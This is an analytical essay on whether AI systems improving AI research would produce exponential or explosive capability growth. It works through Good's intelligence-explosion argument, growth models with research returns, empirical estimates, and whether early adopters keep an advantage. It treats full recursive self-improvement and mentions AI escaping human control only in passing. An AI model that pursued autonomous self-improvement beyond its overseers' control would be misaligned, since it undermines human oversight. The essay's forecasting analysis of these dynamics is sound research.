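# Whether AI self-improvement would produce the exponential gains that early adopters expect

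## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their successors. AI companies already do a modest form of this when they use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next model. Some developers, firms and governments expect this feedback to make AI capabilities grow exponentially or faster, and they expect early adopters to gain the most.

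Four separate claims sit inside that sentence:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself, so that each round of improvement helps to bring about the next.
3. Nothing scarce (chips, electricity, data, human judgement) stops the process.
4. The gains stay with those who were early.

None of these guarantees the next. Spreadsheets presumably help the companies that write spreadsheet software, but this hasn't made spreadsheets improve explosively. AI capabilities could also explode and leave early customers no better off than late ones, if the late ones can buy the same model for less.

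### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The original argument comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

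Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not that the better one could then improve on itself by as much again. Suppose each machine designs a successor, and the first successor is 10 per cent better than its designer. If every later generation also gains 10 per cent, the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the original, and growth continues without limit. If each gain is only half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), no machine ever gets as much as 22 per cent above the starting point. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion. Good left out the premise that each improvement is no harder to find than the last, or at least that the machines' growing ability keeps up with the growing difficulty.

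The philosopher David Chalmers later called a version of this premise the proportionality thesis: within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats it as an open question about returns on investment. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction would grow if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, was above one, and die away if k was below one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late, and without that delay the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The growth of a feedback loop can therefore depend as much on how long each cycle takes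 as on how much each cycle adds.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that uranium proves nothing about minds. He uses k to classify opinions. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because increasing amounts of work produce smaller and smaller improvements. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. An "intelligence explosion" requires a k well above one and a short cycle. His evidence for the explosive case includes human evolution, in which large gains in thinking ability did not take exponentially more evolutionary effort. He calls his own short version of that argument incredibly oversimplified, and it is weak support for a claim about research because natural selection did not depend on ideas to produce its improvements.

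### One term for several things

Yudkowsky also popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think it plausible that the term originated in his texts of 2001 and 2008, which extended Good's argument. In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he argued that a process good at developing other processes, once applied to itself, should either flatline or go "FOOM", and is very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this with him at length that winter.

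People now use the term for different things. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Computer scientists' interest in software that improves itself is older, and Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) traces it back to the beginnings of the field. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term much more broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of altering itself, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some even looser definitions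 would fit almost any technology in history.

So "recursive self-improvement has begun" is true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's. Ord's sense is safer to use because it leaves open whether AI will take over all of the research and whether progress will accelerate.

A stronger claim is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which capabilities rise enormously in a short time. In the mathematical models, capabilities reach infinity by a definite date, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. The usual view is that the models would stop fitting at some point, possibly at a very high level of capability.

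### What goes round the loop

AI developers make models more capable mainly by using more computation ("compute") or by getting more out of the same amount. Training compute is used for a model's final training, while experimental compute is used for the trial runs researchers do to find out what works.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a hypothetical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). If a model that solves 40 per cent of some set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, an improvement that doubles efficiency cuts that cost to $5 million. Amodei writes that companies regularly find small improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes find one of about 2 times, and once in a while find one of about 10 times. He says they spend the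 savings on training smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on one basic measure fell 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

In the self-improvement loop, better algorithms turn a given amount of training compute into a more capable model, which then helps researchers find better algorithms. Uplift measures that help as how many times more a person or organisation gets done with AI than without it. An engineer who finishes four days' work in one has an uplift of four. Uplift alone means only that AI speeds up AI research. An uplift that stayed at four would be a large one-off gain, but it would not make progress keep accelerating.

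### Three shapes of growth

In mathematics, "exponential" describes the shape of growth, whatever its speed, though in everyday speech it often means "very fast". Suppose a capability takes two years to double for the first time. The table shows how many years it takes, counted from the start, to reach each multiple of its original level.

| Shape of growth | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
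|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential: each doubling takes twice as long as the last | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Exponential: every doubling takes two years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

In the top row, capability rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. In the middle row, capability grows by about 41 per cent every year. The bottom row cannot continue past year four, because capability would double infinitely many times before then.

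The bottom row is a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, which Ord retells. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, and Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing the research behind those doublings. Each doubling would make the systems twice as fast, so the next would take half the time. Ord notes that the model ignores the growing number of researchers and amount of capital needed to make chips faster, the time it takes to manufacture each new generation, and the eventual limits set by physics.

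Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any finite date. A capability that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after, and so on, would be one example. The shape of the curve does not determine how much the change would matter to people living through it. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster and left the curve otherwise the same, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

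### What a straight line already means

Reports of AI progress often rely on one of two measures, and both are easy to misread.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. That is an eightfold rise, or one doubling every four months. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. Anthropic reports that the doubling time has shrunk from an earlier seven months, which would make the growth faster than exponential.

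The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. A straight line on a chart of the ECI represents exponential growth in a model's odds of success, though it can look like slow, linear growth. Chess ratings are similar. Ord explains that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, which determines the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiply those odds by ten. If a chess program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent go from even to 10 to 1, then to 100 to 1. On the ECI, a model's odds of success depend on the gap between its score and a benchmark's difficulty, and each extra point multiplies those odds. Acceleration would appear as a line that bends upwards.

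The choice of scale is partly conventional, and Ord stresses that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Exponential growth also doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Spending on chips and researchers has grown very fast, and that could produce a straight line on the ECI without any help from AI.

### Who expects what

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the one it considers unlikely, the trend stalls because the curves turn out to be S-shaped, chips and electricity run short, or more compute and data do not produce the judgement that makes a great researcher. Even then, it expects large changes as today's models spread, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

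Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading for a future of "compounding efficiency gains", in which AI does most of the work of AI development while humans still set the direction and judge the results. Organisations that only use AI also become more efficient over time, until 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This is the clearest statement of what early adopters hope for, but Anthropic offers no calculation behind the numbers. It does name an obstacle, Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the project would finish only ten times faster. For a hundredfold gain, at most 1 per cent of the original work could stay at human speed. Anthropic has already had this problem itself, as human code review became a bottleneck once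 Claude was writing so much of the code.

The remaining scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and the pace depends on the availability of compute or on how quickly the systems find further efficiencies. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance that an AI system will be capable of this by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026). The same article cites a report from Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, in which the productivity boost to AI research could grow tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, so the expectation is not confined to people who sell AI. Anthropic does sell AI and was preparing to list its shares when it published these scenarios, though it also used the occasion to ask for the option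 of slowing AI development.

The idea that an early lead would last comes from a different source, arguments about China. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility, and he was writing about the United States and its allies in a world where China could not get millions of advanced chips. By May 2026 his company, Anthropic, had taken a firmer position. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that an advantage in compute compounds into an advantage in algorithms and then into a durable lead, and that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This still depends on governments denying China chips and access to American models. These arguments are about countries and chip supplies, and they do not apply to early adopters such as a law firm that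 subscribes to a chatbot.

### Early developers and early users

"Early adopters" covers two groups with different prospects. Early developers are companies that use their own AI to build AI. Early users are organisations that buy AI before others do.

The shape of growth matters a great deal to an early developer, which owns the self-improvement loop. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The table above illustrates this. With exponential growth, a rival half a year behind the leader always has 84 per cent of the leader's capability. On Solomonoff's schedule, the same rival has half of it after three and a half years and a third of it three months later. When growth is slower than exponential, the rival gradually catches up in relative terms. These comparisons assume that the rival stays exactly half a year behind, which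 it may not if it can copy the leader's methods.

The developer, not the early user, owns the self-improvement loop. When the developer improves its models, the early user's competitors can buy them too, and may pay less. Amodei mentions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. A firm that waited those 15 months would have got a better model at a much lower price. The advantage an early user can hope to keep is what it learned in the meantime, such as how to reorganise its work around the models. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation can have. If that skill takes years of practice and is hard to copy, starting early could give a firm an advantage even though everyone can buy the same model.

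## Under what conditions does a technology that improves itself grow exponentially?

Two numbers are enough to state exactly the premise that Good left out. They come from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues take as the starting point for their own models of AI. Applied to AI, Jones's equation is:

new efficiency per year = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

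A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and k is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

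The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If β = 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, the team raises efficiency by the same amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as efficiency grows.

### Exponential progress with no self-improvement

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth of efficiency, which is k × L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, the bottom of that fraction grows as efficiency does, so a team of fixed size makes slower and slower percentage progress. Growth stays constant only if the team also grows, and fast enough for the top of the fraction to keep up with the bottom. This happens when:

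growth rate of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency doubles every two years for as long as hiring continues at that pace. This growth is exponential even if people do all of the research.

Several inputs to AI have been growing exponentially at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold annual rise in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well the algorithms use it.

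This kind of exponential growth depends on inputs that keep growing. If a company stopped hiring and β were 1, its efficiency would keep rising, but only linearly. The same was true of the whole economy in Jones's original paper, where technology grew exponentially because the population did, and with it the number of people who could have ideas.

### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the amount of compute they run on is fixed. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore the fixed compute multiplied by A. Ord makes this substitution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Jones's equation becomes:

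new efficiency per year = constant × A^λ × A^(1−β) = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As efficiency rises, growth therefore speeds up only if λ/β, the return to research, exceeds 1, and slows down if it is less than 1.

Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes time T, the second takes 2^(1−λ)T.

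| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 T |
| 1 | equally long | 10 T |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 T |

In the bottom row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 T. If T were one year, a thousandfold gain would take most of a human lifetime for the AI systems in the top row and about 40 months for those in the bottom row. AI has taken over the research completely in all three cases, so full automation alone does not determine whether growth is exponential.

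A λ of 1.5 is odd if taken literally, because two teams would get almost three times as much done as one. Jones assumed that λ was at most 1. The more realistic way to get a return of 1.5 is for ideas to get harder to find more slowly, for example with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5. Each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 6.3 T in total. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between them.

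Substituting AI for researchers makes a bigger assumption, that more copies of a system are as good as a better system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is then like having more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do new kinds of work.

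Ord says that the simple model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not really one of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems right if AI can already do every part of the research, as his version assumes. If it cannot, a very large number of copies may all be stuck on the same problem, and the simple model overestimates how fast AI will improve.

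### Exponential growth is the borderline case

If compute is fixed and AI does the research, efficiency grows exponentially only when λ exactly equals β, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Progress slows down if λ is slightly below β and accelerates if it is slightly above. Exponential gains from self-improvement alone are therefore the least likely outcome in the model, and people who expect them are likely to be expecting either too much or too little.

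Exponential growth is a knife-edge case partly because of the form of the equation. Ord considers a population of AI researchers who learn a little from each other, so that each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the population's size. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every date. Ord regards this as a narrow possibility, because it could also easily fail if ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated each other's work.

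His more important objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real AI systems improve in rounds. Each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, even a second, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot reach infinity by that date.

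Even if each round of improvement takes less time than the last, the total time may still grow without limit, as it does when successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But if each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date. The gain per round then hardly matters, because even gains of 1 unit, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on would pass every finite level by that date.

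Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and developing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains would probably run out soon if the model stayed the same.

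Growth could also become exponential again if generation times fall as AI takes over from people and then reach a floor. Growth would speed up for a while, then settle at a new exponential rate, much faster than the human one, until it met a ceiling. Ord finds this quite plausible, but it requires every round to multiply capability by the same factor. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, and they say that nobody knows where those frictions would set in.

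### Adding up the feedback paths

Jones's equation assumes that λ and β never change and that better algorithms help research in one particular way. Cunningham and colleagues have a method that needs neither assumption. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects, and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1 per cent. The test for self-sustaining acceleration has three steps:

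1. Find every path that leads from existing efficiency to new efficiency per year.
2. Multiply the elasticities along each path.
3. Add the results and see whether the sum exceeds 1.

In Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model, existing efficiency affects new discoveries in two ways. The first is direct, since past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. The second is that efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. The researchers call the second path the core feedback loop.

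Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct elasticity is 0.3, that 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 per cent. The core loop then contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which brings the total to 0.7, and progress slows down unless people or compute are added from outside. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that the 0.2 rises to 0.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

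The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by efficiency. If both are 1 per cent higher, the growth rate is unchanged. For growth to speed up, the yearly improvement has to rise by a larger percentage than efficiency. In Jones's equation, the direct elasticity is 1−β and the core loop adds λ when AI does all the research, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

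Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, and by this arithmetic it isn't strictly necessary either. The paths could still add up to more than 1 with a fixed group of people doing part of the research, provided that AI's help kept getting more valuable. But elasticities can change. As AI becomes abundant, whatever remains scarce (researchers with good judgement, or compute for experiments) tends to limit overall progress, and the sum may fall back below 1.

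In an appendix they also separate the efficiency of training a model from the efficiency of running it, which the simple substitution above treats as one. Running models more efficiently gives the developer more AI labour from the same chips, and that labour can look for ways to make both running and training more efficient still. This adds another path to the sum, so a developer could cross the threshold even if the core loop alone was too weak.

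### Why older technologies didn't take off by themselves

Many technologies help to make better versions of themselves. Engineers use computers to design chips, and better chips then run better design software (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Chips improved exponentially for decades, but that alone does not show that this loop was responsible.

The loop was real but probably very weak. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity. If computing accounts for 5 per cent of a chip company's research spending, computers that are 1 per cent better value would add only about 0.05 per cent to its research effort. The loop would then sustain itself only if the return to research were above 20. The rest of the effort came from engineers, laboratories and factory equipment,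 which faster computers did not increase. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, as Jones's model predicts when the feedback is too weak.

AI could be different because it can supply the research labour. Its share of the work might start at a few per cent, as with the chip designer's computer, and rise towards 100 per cent. If AI did all the work, and extra copies were as useful as extra people, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would add a full 1 per cent to research effort. The return to research would then only have to be above 1.

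Human population growth seems to be one historical example of a feedback loop strong enough to produce at least exponential growth. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and growth accelerated over the very long run. The loop weakened when richer societies stopped turning extra income into more children. A similar loop in AI might not weaken in this way, because developers would presumably keep spending extra income on computing power.

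### The loop through money

The analysis so far has held compute fixed, but AI companies can buy more as their revenue grows. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that companies use to build still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual companies, though much of the money still comes from investors betting on future revenue.

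The loop through training compute can sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. Suppose that 1 per cent more training compute makes a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and that the company's stock of compute grows in line with its income. The loop would then sustain an acceleration by itself if each 1 per cent of extra capability raised the company's income by more than 2 per cent. A weaker loop would still add to the effect of the other loops.

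*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for explosive growth, meaning faster than exponential, when many feedback loops operate at once. It models the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

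Sectors that would slow down separately can therefore accelerate together. Take two sectors, software and chips, and suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either raises the pace of its own further improvement by 0.7 per cent and the pace of the other's by 0.4 per cent. Separately, each is below 1. If both are 1 per cent better, each improves 1.1 per cent faster, and the pair accelerates. With more sectors and unequal effects the sum is harder, but the principle is the same. (The mathematical test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects exceeds 1.)

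In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5 per cent of research in other sectors, leads to infinite output within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. But the speed of automation is much of what is in dispute, and the six-year figure depends on the simulation's assumptions.

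Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar view. It puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These figures are judgements that draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the network paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The two loops with better odds require factories, and a company could go round the software loop many times while it waited for a new chip plant.

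### What automation does to the wider economy

The economic work on these questions goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The paper divides production into tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and derives what happens to growth as machines take over more of them. The effect depends on which tasks the machines take over and whether output still requires the others.

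If every task is needed and one can't easily replace another, automation can produce ordinary growth. Suppose that each year machines take over the same fraction of the tasks people still do. Output from the automated tasks becomes plentiful and cheap, but the remaining human tasks limit total output, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones thought that much of the automation of the last two centuries might fit this pattern.

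If machines do all the work of producing goods, growth accelerates. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and the economy can use that output to build more. If technology also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises exponentially, though output remains finite at every date.

Automating research can produce infinite output in a finite time, and partial automation may be enough. Suppose that 1 per cent better technology eventually gives the economy 1.5 per cent more capital, and that 1 per cent more capital (computers, laboratories) speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. Through capital, 1 per cent better technology then speeds up research by 0.75 per cent. Growth explodes if the direct effect of past ideas on new ones, 1−β, is greater than 0.25, so that the two effects add up to more than 1. Growth does not explode if ideas get harder to find too quickly to meet this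 condition. It also does not explode if people must still do some essential task that no other task can replace, however good the machines become at everything else.

In their review of the economics of transformative AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. They also conclude that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. The early developers' loop, which relies on automating research, is therefore the less certain of the two routes to explosive growth in the economy as a whole.

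### Accelerations that stay narrow or run out

AI could also become rapidly better at improving AI without becoming rapidly better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether efficiency accelerates. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain continues to carry over to them.

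They argue plausibly that it might not, because much valuable work has no clear test of success and may depend on data that nobody has collected. Finding a faster algorithm, by contrast, is a well-defined task, and a computer can check the result by running it. Ord similarly observes that reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, has worked well where a program can check the answer, but that performance might level off where none can. If so, even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that is better than people at everything.

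An acceleration like this would help early developers and perhaps mathematicians and programmers, whose results are also easy to check. An early user who negotiates contracts for a living might notice little. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they don't rule out spillovers. For instance, a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

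Acceleration can also be real but temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, a training process might have two necessary parts that each use half of the compute, only one of which AI can improve. Making that part ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55 per cent of what it was, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making it a hundred times more efficient brings the overall gain to just under 2-fold, and no further improvement to that part can push the gain past 2-fold. Someone who measured progress during the first few months could mistake this for self-sustaining acceleration.

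A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If the programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, perfect programs would only double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have a long way to go. AI will probably help first with work that takes little compute to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. Help with designing new kinds of model will probably come later, because the only good test of a design may be to train a model. In a note for METR, two of the researchers behind the paper discuss these and other ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

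## Do improvements to AI become harder to find?

The return to research, λ/β, is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. If efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially for a long time, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The same ratio, the return r, determines how quickly research effort must grow. To keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace, a field must multiply its effort by 2^(1/r) for each doubling. That is four times the effort if the return is 0.5, twice if it is 1, and 1.41 times if it is 2. Improvements get harder to find at all of these values, but fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would still accelerate at any return above 1, because each doubling of efficiency would also double the number of AI researchers.

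### Chips and the American economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). Across various industries, products and firms, they found that research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher fell sharply. Their main example is the computer chip, where doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

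The return to research in chips was high, even though research effort rose 18-fold. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over the four decades, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. That makes the return about 5, and each doubling of density needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. A return of 5 is still well short of the 20 that a chip company would need if computers accounted for only 5 per cent of its research spending, as in the earlier example.

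The return for the whole American economy is much lower. Economists measure the economy's technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Between 1948 and 2014, this productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors' central estimate is 0.32. At that return, research effort has to rise almost ninefold each time productivity doubles to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

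*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed these data and found them less informative than they look. Bloom's team had estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates, although a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. A bigger problem is that productivity and effort rose almost in step, so the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The paper could not even rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that measured research effort had no influence on productivity.

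Researchers also dispute what counts as an idea. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that American firms' patents per unit of research spending are increasing, but that firms' average growth has declined after accounting for growth in patents. If patents are a fair count of ideas, firms are finding as many as ever but growing less. This dispute matters less for AI because the feedback loop depends on efficiency gains, however many ideas it takes to produce them.

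### Returns in software

Software is a closer comparison to AI than the whole economy is. The best data Erdil and his co-authors found are for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They converted its rating gains into efficiency gains, and measured effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day on the project's shared computers. From about 255 observations of efficiency, they estimated a return of 0.825.

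Dividing the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55 per cent) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23 per cent) would have given a return of 2.4, almost three times the estimate above. Division is reliable only after both series have settled into steady growth, and these hadn't. Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. A method from outside a field can make it productive again after its older ideas have been largely used up, and an estimate based on years without such a jump would not include that effect.

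The researchers had only a single average rate of improvement for each of four other fields: computer vision (recognising what is in an image), reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits). They therefore combined each rate with deliberately vague starting assumptions. They measured effort by counting how many people had written papers on each subject. The last column of the table follows from the 2^(1/r) rule. The range for chess is rough and was calculated from the standard error.

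| Field | Return to research | 90 per cent range | Effort needed for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 1.2 times |

Improvements got harder to find in all five fields, but the best estimate of the return to research is above 1 in four of them. If AI systems had done all the research in those four fields, and extra copies had been as good as extra people, progress there would have accelerated.

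These five estimates are weak evidence for acceleration. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate is the least reliable. Its rate of improvement comes from a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for chips. Chess, which has by far the most data, is the only field with a best estimate below 1. Even in chess, progress may have attracted effort as well as resulted from it, since people tend to join projects that look promising.

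Cunningham and colleagues cite this study, together with a 2025 analysis of AI by Eth and Davidson, as evidence that algorithmic progress does not accelerate with a fixed number of researchers and no help from AI. That establishes that β is above zero, but not whether the return is above or below 1, which is what matters once AI does the research.

These estimates describe research by humans, and AI systems might do better or worse. Each new AI model is usually a better researcher than the last, so counting copies understates how fast the total research effort is growing. If difficulty rises by 60 per cent with each doubling of efficiency, as the estimate for computer vision implies, doubling the number of researchers would more than offset the increase, especially if the researchers were also better.

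But a thousand copies of one model may also have much the same ideas, which would make λ lower for them than for a thousand people. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents worked in parallel. He concludes that adding agents solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He says he has less experimental data than he would like and that the pattern may change.

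### How fast have AI algorithms improved?

Researchers disagree about how fast AI itself is becoming more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates. In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year. Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimated a factor of 3.5 in 2025, and Ho estimated a factor of 10 in 2026. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found slower growth, from a factor of 1.5 a year for small models to 2.5 for the largest.

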